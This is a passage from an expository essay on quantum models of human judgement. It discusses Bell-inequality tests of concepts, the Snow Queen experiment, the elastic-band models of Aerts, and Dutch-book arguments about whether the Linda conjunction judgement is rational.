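To exclude more classical models, Tull and Ozawa turn from questions in sequence to judgements that people make in parallel. Suppose that a participant watches a video and answers one question about the sound and one about the picture. The question about the sound is either A ("Is it loud?") or A′ ("Is it far away?"), and the one about the picture is either B ("Is it red?") or B′ ("Is it natural?"). Let M(A, B) be the share of people who give matching answers to A and B, and let

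T = M(A, B) + M(A′, B) + M(A′, B′) − M(A, B′).

If everyone has a definite answer to each of the four questions, and that answer does not depend on which question is asked about the other part of the video, T lies between 0 and 2. T could reach 3 only if A matched B, B matched A′ and A′ matched B′ while A did not match B′. It could fall below 0 only if A matched B′ while the other three pairs all differed. Both cases are impossible. This is a version of the Bell inequality, which John Bell introduced in physics in 1964.

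In quantum theory, T can range from −0.41 to 2.41. It can reach the upper limit if each part has its own plane and the pair is in an entangled state, meaning a joint state that is not a mixture of separate states of the parts. In one such state, two answers match with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lines. With A at 0°, B at 22.5°, A′ at 45° and B′ at 67.5°, the first three terms are 0.854 each and the last is 0.146. The probability of a "yes" to each question is 0.5, whichever question is paired with it.

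If the question about the picture changes the share of "yes" answers about the sound, then one part of the judgement has influenced the other, and the inequality no longer applies. Physicists call the absence of such changes no-signalling. A convincing experiment would have to violate the inequality while satisfying no-signalling.

Even a Bell violation without signalling would prove less in psychology than in physics. A person could pick the first answer at random and repeat it for the second question, except when the questions are A and B′, which always get opposite answers. Each "yes" then has a probability of 0.5 in every pair, so no-signalling holds, and T is 3. Yet this person is a very simple classical system in the wide sense. Tull and Ozawa prove that all parallel data without signalling have a classical Markov model if one system may see both questions. A Bell test excludes only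 classical models in which two separate parts of the mind each handle one question. Physicists can keep their two measurements far apart, but psychologists cannot separate two halves of a judgement that way. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge that the argument against classical models would depend on how natural the separation is.

### Entangled concepts and the Snow Queen

Several experiments with concepts have violated the inequality. In a 2018 experiment by Aerts and colleagues, people chose the best example of "two different wind directions". The first direction came from either {north, south} or {east, west}, and the second from either {north-east, south-west} or {south-east, north-west}. In another experiment, by Peter Bruza and colleagues, people interpreted odd phrases such as "ring pen" after a prompt that favoured one sense of each word, and the researchers recorded whether people interpreted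 each word in the prompted sense.

Tull and Ozawa reject these experiments as Bell tests because none satisfies no-signalling. For example, people chose north-east over south-west 38 per cent of the time when the other choice was between north and south, and 55 per cent when it was between east and west. People were looking for two directions that made a good pair, so each choice depended on the options in the other.

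Aerts replied by treating each pair of questions as a single entangled measurement. Tull and Ozawa answered that Bell's theorem then no longer rules out a classical model, because such a model can also give each pair of questions its own distribution.

Dzhafarov's approach corrects for signalling by requiring the violation to exceed the sum of the four changes in the shares of "yes". The table applies this test to the published proportions, with the minus sign in T placed on whichever pair gives the largest violation.

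| Experiment | T (allowed: 0 to 2) | Size of violation | Sum of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind directions | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| "Ring pen" | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Snow Queen, correct answers | 3 | 1 | Not fixed by the design |

Neither of the first two violations remains after the correction. Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov therefore designed an experiment to make the violation as large as possible, and reported it in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017). Participants read about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. The evil Snow Queen and the kind Gerda are beautiful, while the evil troll and the kind Finn woman are unattractive. Each participant was then told to choose one character and one trait so that the two choices fit the story. The characters were either Gerda and the troll or the Snow Queen and the Finn woman, and the traits were either beautiful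 and unattractive or kind and evil.

If "beautiful", "kind", Gerda and the Snow Queen each count as "yes", correct answers match in three of the four combinations. They are opposite in the fourth, where people choose between the Snow Queen and the Finn woman and between "kind" and "evil". So T is 3, the highest possible value. The instructions did not determine how often people would choose each character, or whether that would change with the traits on offer. The changes were small enough for Cervantes and Dzhafarov to conclude that the choices were contextual in the strict sense.

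The design is clever, but it shows little about the mind. Anyone who picks a character at random and looks up the trait in the story will produce the pattern, as would a short computer program. The follow-up, *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018), accepts that one could criticise the design because choosing a character is so different from choosing a trait. The result is also a problem for quantum models. A value of 3 exceeds the quantum limit of 2.41, so correct answers without signalling would rule out a quantum model with two separate parts as firmly as a classical one.

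### Why Hilbert space?

If psychologists abandon classical probability, they need a reason to choose quantum theory over a more general model. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi have developed a wider family of models, which they illustrate with a mechanical device. An elastic band is stretched along a diameter of a sphere, from a "no" end to a "yes" end. A particle on the sphere represents the person's state. The particle drops straight onto the band and sticks to it. The band then breaks at a random point, and the piece holding the particle pulls it to one end, which represents the person's answer.

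If the band is equally likely to break anywhere, the device follows the Born rule. Suppose that the particle starts 60° from the "yes" end. It lands three quarters of the way from "no" to "yes", so the probability of "yes" is 0.75. But a band that can break only in its middle half gives "yes" with certainty. The way the band breaks thus provides a probability rule, and the Born rule is one among many. (Particles and elastic bands are themselves classical in the wide sense.)

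Aerts and colleagues use bands that break evenly within one stretch and nowhere else. They fit the Clinton-Gore and baseball polls exactly, which the Born rule cannot do if each answer is a line in a two-dimensional space. The exact fit is no achievement, because the model has seven adjustable numbers for six independent proportions. More interesting is an equation that the line model implies even when people receive information before each question:

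p(A yes, B no) × p(A no, B no) = p(A no, B yes) × p(A yes, B yes).

The two sides of the equation are 0.013 and 0.087 for the Clinton-Gore poll, and 0.104 and 0.006 for the baseball poll. So the line model fails even if the information about the players explains why the QQ equality fails. But projections in larger spaces do not have to satisfy the equation, and a mixture of two groups with different angles between their lines closely reproduces the Clinton-Gore proportions. Aerts and colleagues' description of the data as "irreducibly non-Hilbertian" is therefore too strong.

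In *The unreasonable success of quantum probability I*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) explain why the Born rule works as often as it does when so many other rules are possible. They argue that each participant has a different mind, and so a different band, and that researchers average over all of them. Suppose each band is divided into ten equal pieces, some weak and some strong. If no piece is more likely to be weak than another across people, the average band is equally likely to break in any piece, and the average answers follow the Born rule. On this view, quantum probability is a first approximation for when nobody knows how people choose.

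The argument is appealing because it would explain the Born rule without any quantum process, but it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If we treat equal angles on the sphere alike, instead of equal lengths on the band, the average probability of "yes" at 60° is 0.67 instead of 0.75. Nothing about human minds determines which division is right. Aerts and colleagues' own results also count against the argument, since nearly 900 people answered both questions in the Clinton-Gore poll and the bands that fit their answers still break unevenly. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* allows that the Born rule can fail when the averaging is too limited, but if 900 people are too few, the argument can hardly explain the rule's successes in experiments with a hundred.

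Khrennikov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that psychologists use generalised probabilistic theories, which physicists developed to compare quantum theory with its alternatives. In such a theory, the states form a convex set, so a mixture of any two states is also a state. For a classical system with three possibilities, the set is a triangle, and each point can be written as a mixture of the corners in only one way. For a complex two-dimensional Hilbert space, the set is a ball. Other theories use other shapes, such as a square whose corners are the four pairs of answers to two questions. In this square, an even mixture of two opposite corners is the same state as an even mixture of the other two. Two systems of this kind can reach a T of 3 without signalling.

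Tull and Ozawa say that Khrennikov and colleagues use these theories for mental states that arise from neural activity. Tull and Ozawa extend the approach to several systems at once. They also suggest that the best theory of judgement might be a classical one that resembles quantum theory only in that asking a question disturbs the person who answers it.

Theories more general than Hilbert space can fit more possible results and so predict less, as do the classical models that store the data. The bands of Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi fit both polls that satisfy the QQ equality and polls that violate it, and a theory that admits any convex set of states does not imply the equality either. Projections in Hilbert space do imply it, and most of the surveys satisfy it. That is the best empirical reason for choosing Hilbert space over the more general theories, although the repeat-choice and twelve-state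 models show that it does not favour Hilbert space over every classical model.

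## Whether quantum judgements can be called rational

A model can predict people's judgements without showing that those judgements are good. Psychologists call the Linda judgement a fallacy because it breaks the rules of classical probability, which they use as a standard of correct reasoning. Some advocates of quantum cognition find this standard too narrow. They argue that if the questions about Linda are incompatible, a person who rates "feminist and bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" may be reasoning coherently by the rules of quantum probability.

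There is a precedent for changing the standard of rationality. *Perspectives on correctness in probabilistic inference from psychology* (Pothos, Basieva and colleagues, 2019) describes a task with four cards marked A, B, 1 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Only A and 1 can refute the rule, so they are the logically correct choices, but many people choose A and 2. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that, under most circumstances, turning over A and 2 can be expected to teach a person most about the rule.

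Calling quantum judgements rational means that people who judge this way make no mistake. The quantum model could match the numbers people give, and explain why they give them, without showing that they are right. Similarly, a good theory of an optical illusion describes and explains why two equal lines look unequal, but people who judge the lines unequal are still mistaken.

Following the rules of quantum probability is not enough to make a judgement rational. In *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021) point out that someone who answers "yes" to every question is correct by the rule "always answer yes", but this doesn't make the answers rational. They look for a test that presupposes neither classical nor quantum probability theory, and they find one in betting.

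### Dutch books

*Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (2013) treats a person's probability for A as the price at which they should be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that loses the person money whatever happens. For example, someone who prices "rain tomorrow" at $0.60 and "no rain tomorrow" at $0.50 will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1. If the prices added up to $0.90, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from them and again make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents.

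To avoid a sure loss on similar bets, a person must also set prices that obey Kolmogorov's other rules for probabilities. The price of a bet on B that the bookmaker cancels if A turns out false must match Kolmogorov's definition of the probability of B given A. Prices that obey all these rules never expose a person to a sure loss. But the test assumes small stakes and a person who neither seeks nor avoids risk.

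### Pitowsky's quantum gambles

The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, in *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements*, uses bets to derive the rules of quantum probability. His "quantum gamble" has four stages:

1. Someone prepares a physical system by a method known to everybody.
2. A bookmaker announces several incompatible measurements, and the bettor bets on the outcomes of each.
3. The bookmaker chooses one measurement and returns the money staked on the others.
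4. Someone performs the chosen measurement, and the bookmaker settles the bets on it.

Pitowsky sets two rules for the bettor. Within each measurement, the prices must obey classical probability, because only the bets on one measurement remain after the third stage, and the game is then no different from betting on a die. An outcome shared by two measurements must have the same price in both. These rules are additivity and noncontextuality, the premises of Gleason's theorem, so if the gamble includes every frame of a space with three or more dimensions, the prices must follow the Born rule. When one such gamble follows another on the same system, the Lüders rule gives the prices of conditional bets.

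Even a finite gamble restricts the prices. One of Pitowsky's examples has seven measurements with three outcomes each. Suppose that an outcome x has a price of 1. It shares one measurement with a and another with b, so a and b have a price of 0. The other measurement that contains a has c and e as its remaining outcomes, so c + e = 1. Likewise, d + g = 1 in the other measurement that contains b. A further measurement contains both e and g, so e + g ≤ 1, and hence c + d ≥ 1. Finally, an outcome z shares one measurement with c and another with d, so z can be at most 1 − c and at most 1 − d. Adding these limits gives 2z ≤ 1. Certainty about x thus forces the price of z down to 0.5 or less, although no measurement contains both. (The Born rule gives z exactly 0.1.)

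A Dutch book argument supports only the rule about single measurements. A bettor who pays 0.3 for an outcome in one measurement and 0.5 for the same outcome in another faces no sure loss, because the bookmaker carries out only one of the measurements and returns the stake on the other. Pitowsky replies that this bettor has misunderstood the game, like someone who thinks a coin has a third side, "belly", which tossing always hides. That person could still bet on heads and tails without facing a sure loss.

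A single election result settles both the list "Democrat, non-Democrat" and the list "Democrat, Republican, Independent", so the bookmaker has no reason to return any stakes. A person who prices "Democrat" differently in the two lists therefore faces a sure loss. Pitowsky's gamble protects a person with quantum prices from such a loss only where nobody can settle all the bets at once.

### The argument for quantum judgements

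The most developed defence comes from Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*. Their argument has four premises:

1. Judgements are rational, at least where people are indifferent to risk, if no Dutch book is possible against them.
2. No Dutch book is possible if the prices obey the rules for certainty, exclusive events and conditional bets.
3. Quantum probabilities obey those rules as long as one considers a single order of questions.
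4. A question that follows an incompatible one is a different question from the same words asked alone, so the two can have different prices.

The premise about single orders follows from the Born and Lüders rules. To support the premise about changed questions, Pothos and colleagues use the example of an electron whose vertical spin is "up". If a physicist measures its vertical spin directly, the result is never "down". If the physicist measures the horizontal spin first and then the vertical spin, the results are "right" and then "down" one time in four. A bettor can therefore pay 0.25 for "right, and then down" and nothing for "down" on its own. These prices resemble a conjunction fallacy, but no bookmaker can exploit them because they concern two different experiments.

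A classical theorist can do the same by giving "bank teller" alone and "bank teller" after "feminist" separate probability spaces. Pothos and colleagues accept this but prefer the quantum version because its geometry relates the two spaces. That may be a reason to prefer the quantum model as an explanation, but it doesn't make the judgements more rational.

### The Linda bet

In the textbook example, "feminist and bank teller" has a probability of 0.093 and "bank teller" has a probability of 0.024. Suppose a person uses these probabilities as prices, buying a ticket that pays $1 if the conjunction is true and selling one that pays $1 if "bank teller" is true. The person pays 9.3 cents and receives 2.4 cents, so they are down 6.9 cents before either bet is settled.

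| Linda is | Ticket bought pays | Ticket sold costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | $1 | $1 | −$0.069 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | $1 | −$1.069 |
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$0.069 |

The person loses at least 6.9 cents in every case, because the ticket on the conjunction can pay only if the person also has to pay out on the other ticket. The bookmaker can therefore profit without having an opinion about Linda.

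If "bank teller" on the two tickets refers to different questions, there is a fourth case, in which Linda is not a bank teller but is a feminist and a "bank teller in the context of feminism". The person would then win 93.1 cents, so the loss is no longer certain. *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* defines a Dutch book as a loss in every outcome that the bettor ["deems possible"]. By that definition, the bets would not be a Dutch book for anyone who really thought the fourth case possible.

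 But few people would pass the test in that paper once they saw the case spelled out.

Treating the two tickets as referring to different questions about Linda's job also removes the classical restriction on their prices without putting a quantum one in its place. *Betting on Quantum Objects* (Steeger 2017) uses a theorem by Kühr and Mundici which implies that prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are a weighted average of the ways the bets could pay out. If the tickets refer to the same question, the possible payouts on "bank teller" and the conjunction are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and no weighted average of these gives the conjunction a higher price than "bank teller". Different questions would also let the conjunction pay when "bank teller" does not. This adds (0, 1), which makes every pair of prices between 0 and 1 a weighted average of the payouts. A person could then price "bank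 teller" at 0.01 and the conjunction at 0.99 without facing a sure loss.

Steeger proves that the Born rule itself can serve as the standard if the tickets pay out differently. Suppose a bookmaker knows the state vector of a quantum system and pays out on each ticket the fraction of a dollar that the Born rule assigns to it. Then the prices that avoid a sure loss are exactly those given by density operators. But Linda has no such vector for a bookmaker to know. In the models of Busemeyer and Pothos, the vector represents the beliefs of the person judging her.

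The difficulty remains if estimates are judged by accuracy instead of bets. Steeger (2018), in *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, calls estimates coherent if no others are guaranteed to be more accurate. Quantum estimates, including some that fail a betting test, meet this standard only if one assumes that the true chances come from quantum states.

### Can anyone settle both bets?

Defenders can reply that nobody settles incompatible questions together. Pothos and colleagues argued in 2021 that a person is safe from Dutch books if they bet only on outcomes from one arrangement of questions. Such a person might bet on the four combinations of "feminist" and "bank teller" but refuse to combine those bets with one on "bank teller" alone. This refusal is sensible if asking one question can change the answer to the next.

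In physics, this restriction has a firmer basis than caution, because no human bookmaker can measure two incompatible quantities at the same time. Pitowsky, in *Quantum Mechanics as a Theory of Probability*, holds that people can bet only on events they could record, and that measuring one such quantity leaves no certain record of the other, even in principle. According to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), he regarded the idea that incompatible propositions have truth values simultaneously as an erroneous "metaphysical assumption".

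Linda either is a feminist bank teller or is not. Her employer can confirm her job, and checking it does not change her politics. The psychologist Steven Sloman raised this objection with Pothos and colleagues, saying that in any world he knows "there is the equivalent of a registry for people". Questions about her job and her politics may be incompatible in the mind of the person judging her, but bets on the answers pay according to the facts. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) argues that an agent who believes a system to be quantum must use the Born rule or risk a Dutch book. That argument applies only to agents who hold this belief, and nobody has reason to hold it about Linda's employment.

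A defender of the Linda judgement must therefore deny either that "bank teller" means the same on both tickets or that the person would trade both at the stated prices. Refusing the trade avoids the loss, but then the numbers are no longer fair prices for facts about Linda. A critic must reject the premise about changed questions in Linda's case, but need not reject it for electrons. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, because the same record settles both tickets.

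Pothos and colleagues looked for evidence that the meaning of "bank teller" changes. They recruited 1,838 people online for a study of three scenarios and asked those in the Linda groups to imagine 100 women who fit her description. One group was asked on a separate screen how many of the women were bank tellers. Another saw that question together with the ones about feminists and feminist bank tellers. The average estimates were about 9 and 11 women, respectively, when converted back from the logarithmic scale used in the analysis (p = 0.043).

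This is weak evidence for a change of meaning, since a high rating for "feminist" could raise the next rating. Even if the meaning did change, anyone who rated the conjunction above "bank teller" on the same screen would still face a sure loss, because both ratings belong to the same context.

The researchers do not defend the Linda judgement consistently. In 2017 they called it an error, since a public record could settle whether Linda is a bank teller. In 2019, Pothos and colleagues were more sympathetic, suggesting that after the question about feminism, people might take the question about bank telling to be about typical jobs for feminists. They still conceded that it is a fallacy to think a Scandinavian more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. By 2021 they concluded that the Linda judgement is "still irrational", though the mistake may lie in treating compatible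 questions as incompatible rather than in the calculation that follows.

They do describe cases in which a similar judgement is sound. A baby called Eve sleeps on her front 90 per cent of the time, but looking in on her wakes her, and half the time she then rolls over. If her parents look in at ten, the probability that she is on her front at ten and on her back at eleven is 0.45. If they do not look in, the probability that she is on her back at eleven is only 0.10. Both numbers are right, but classical probability also gives them once we specify whether the parents look in. The example supports considering how a question disturbs its subject, but it does not support a special quantum standard of rationality.

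The same reasoning applies to bets on opinion polls. Someone who sets different prices for a bet on "yes" to the Clinton question depending on whether it is asked first is betting sensibly on how respondents behave, but this does not show that the respondents are sensible to change their answers.

Some of the errors people make would still be errors under the quantum standard, because, like classical probability, it rules out double conjunction fallacies and opposite outcomes whose probabilities add up to more than 1.

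### Limited resources

Another defence is that the judgements can be wrong but come from a sensible way of saving effort. If n yes-no questions are all compatible and every combination of answers is possible, their common space needs 2ⁿ dimensions, which is 1,024 for ten questions and over a million for twenty. Incompatible questions can share a smaller space. In the extreme case they all fit in a plane, where each new question needs only another pair of perpendicular lines.

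Pothos and colleagues suggest that people may use incompatible representations as shortcuts for this reason. They cite evidence that people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test are more likely to use compatible ones. Blutner and beim Graben's firefly argument also relies on limited capacity. They complain that research on bounded rationality has produced a toolbox of separate heuristics, with parameters that fit people's choices without explaining them.

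Saving space is a promising but incomplete explanation, because classical shortcuts can save just as much. In a real plane, ten angles determine the probabilities of all the answers to ten questions in any order. A person who treated the ten answers as independent would also need only ten numbers. A model in which the answers depend on one yes-no background factor, such as whether Linda has kept her student politics, would need 21 numbers and allow the answers to be correlated. Neither classical shortcut could violate the conjunction rule. Saving space therefore explains why people might avoid a full joint distribution, but not why they would choose incompatible questions over a simpler classical model.

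Whether the shortcut is justified depends on how much effort it saves and how much harm its errors do. The Linda error costs 6.9 cents per dollar ticket, and only when someone offers both trades. A doctor who misjudges which symptoms to expect could do more harm. Pothos and colleagues leave to future work whether people use incompatible questions to simplify their thinking at all. Even if the shortcut saved enough effort to be worthwhile, that would justify the habit of using it rather than each judgement it produces. A person who noticed that they had priced "feminist and bank teller" above "bank teller" would still have good reason to change one of the prices.
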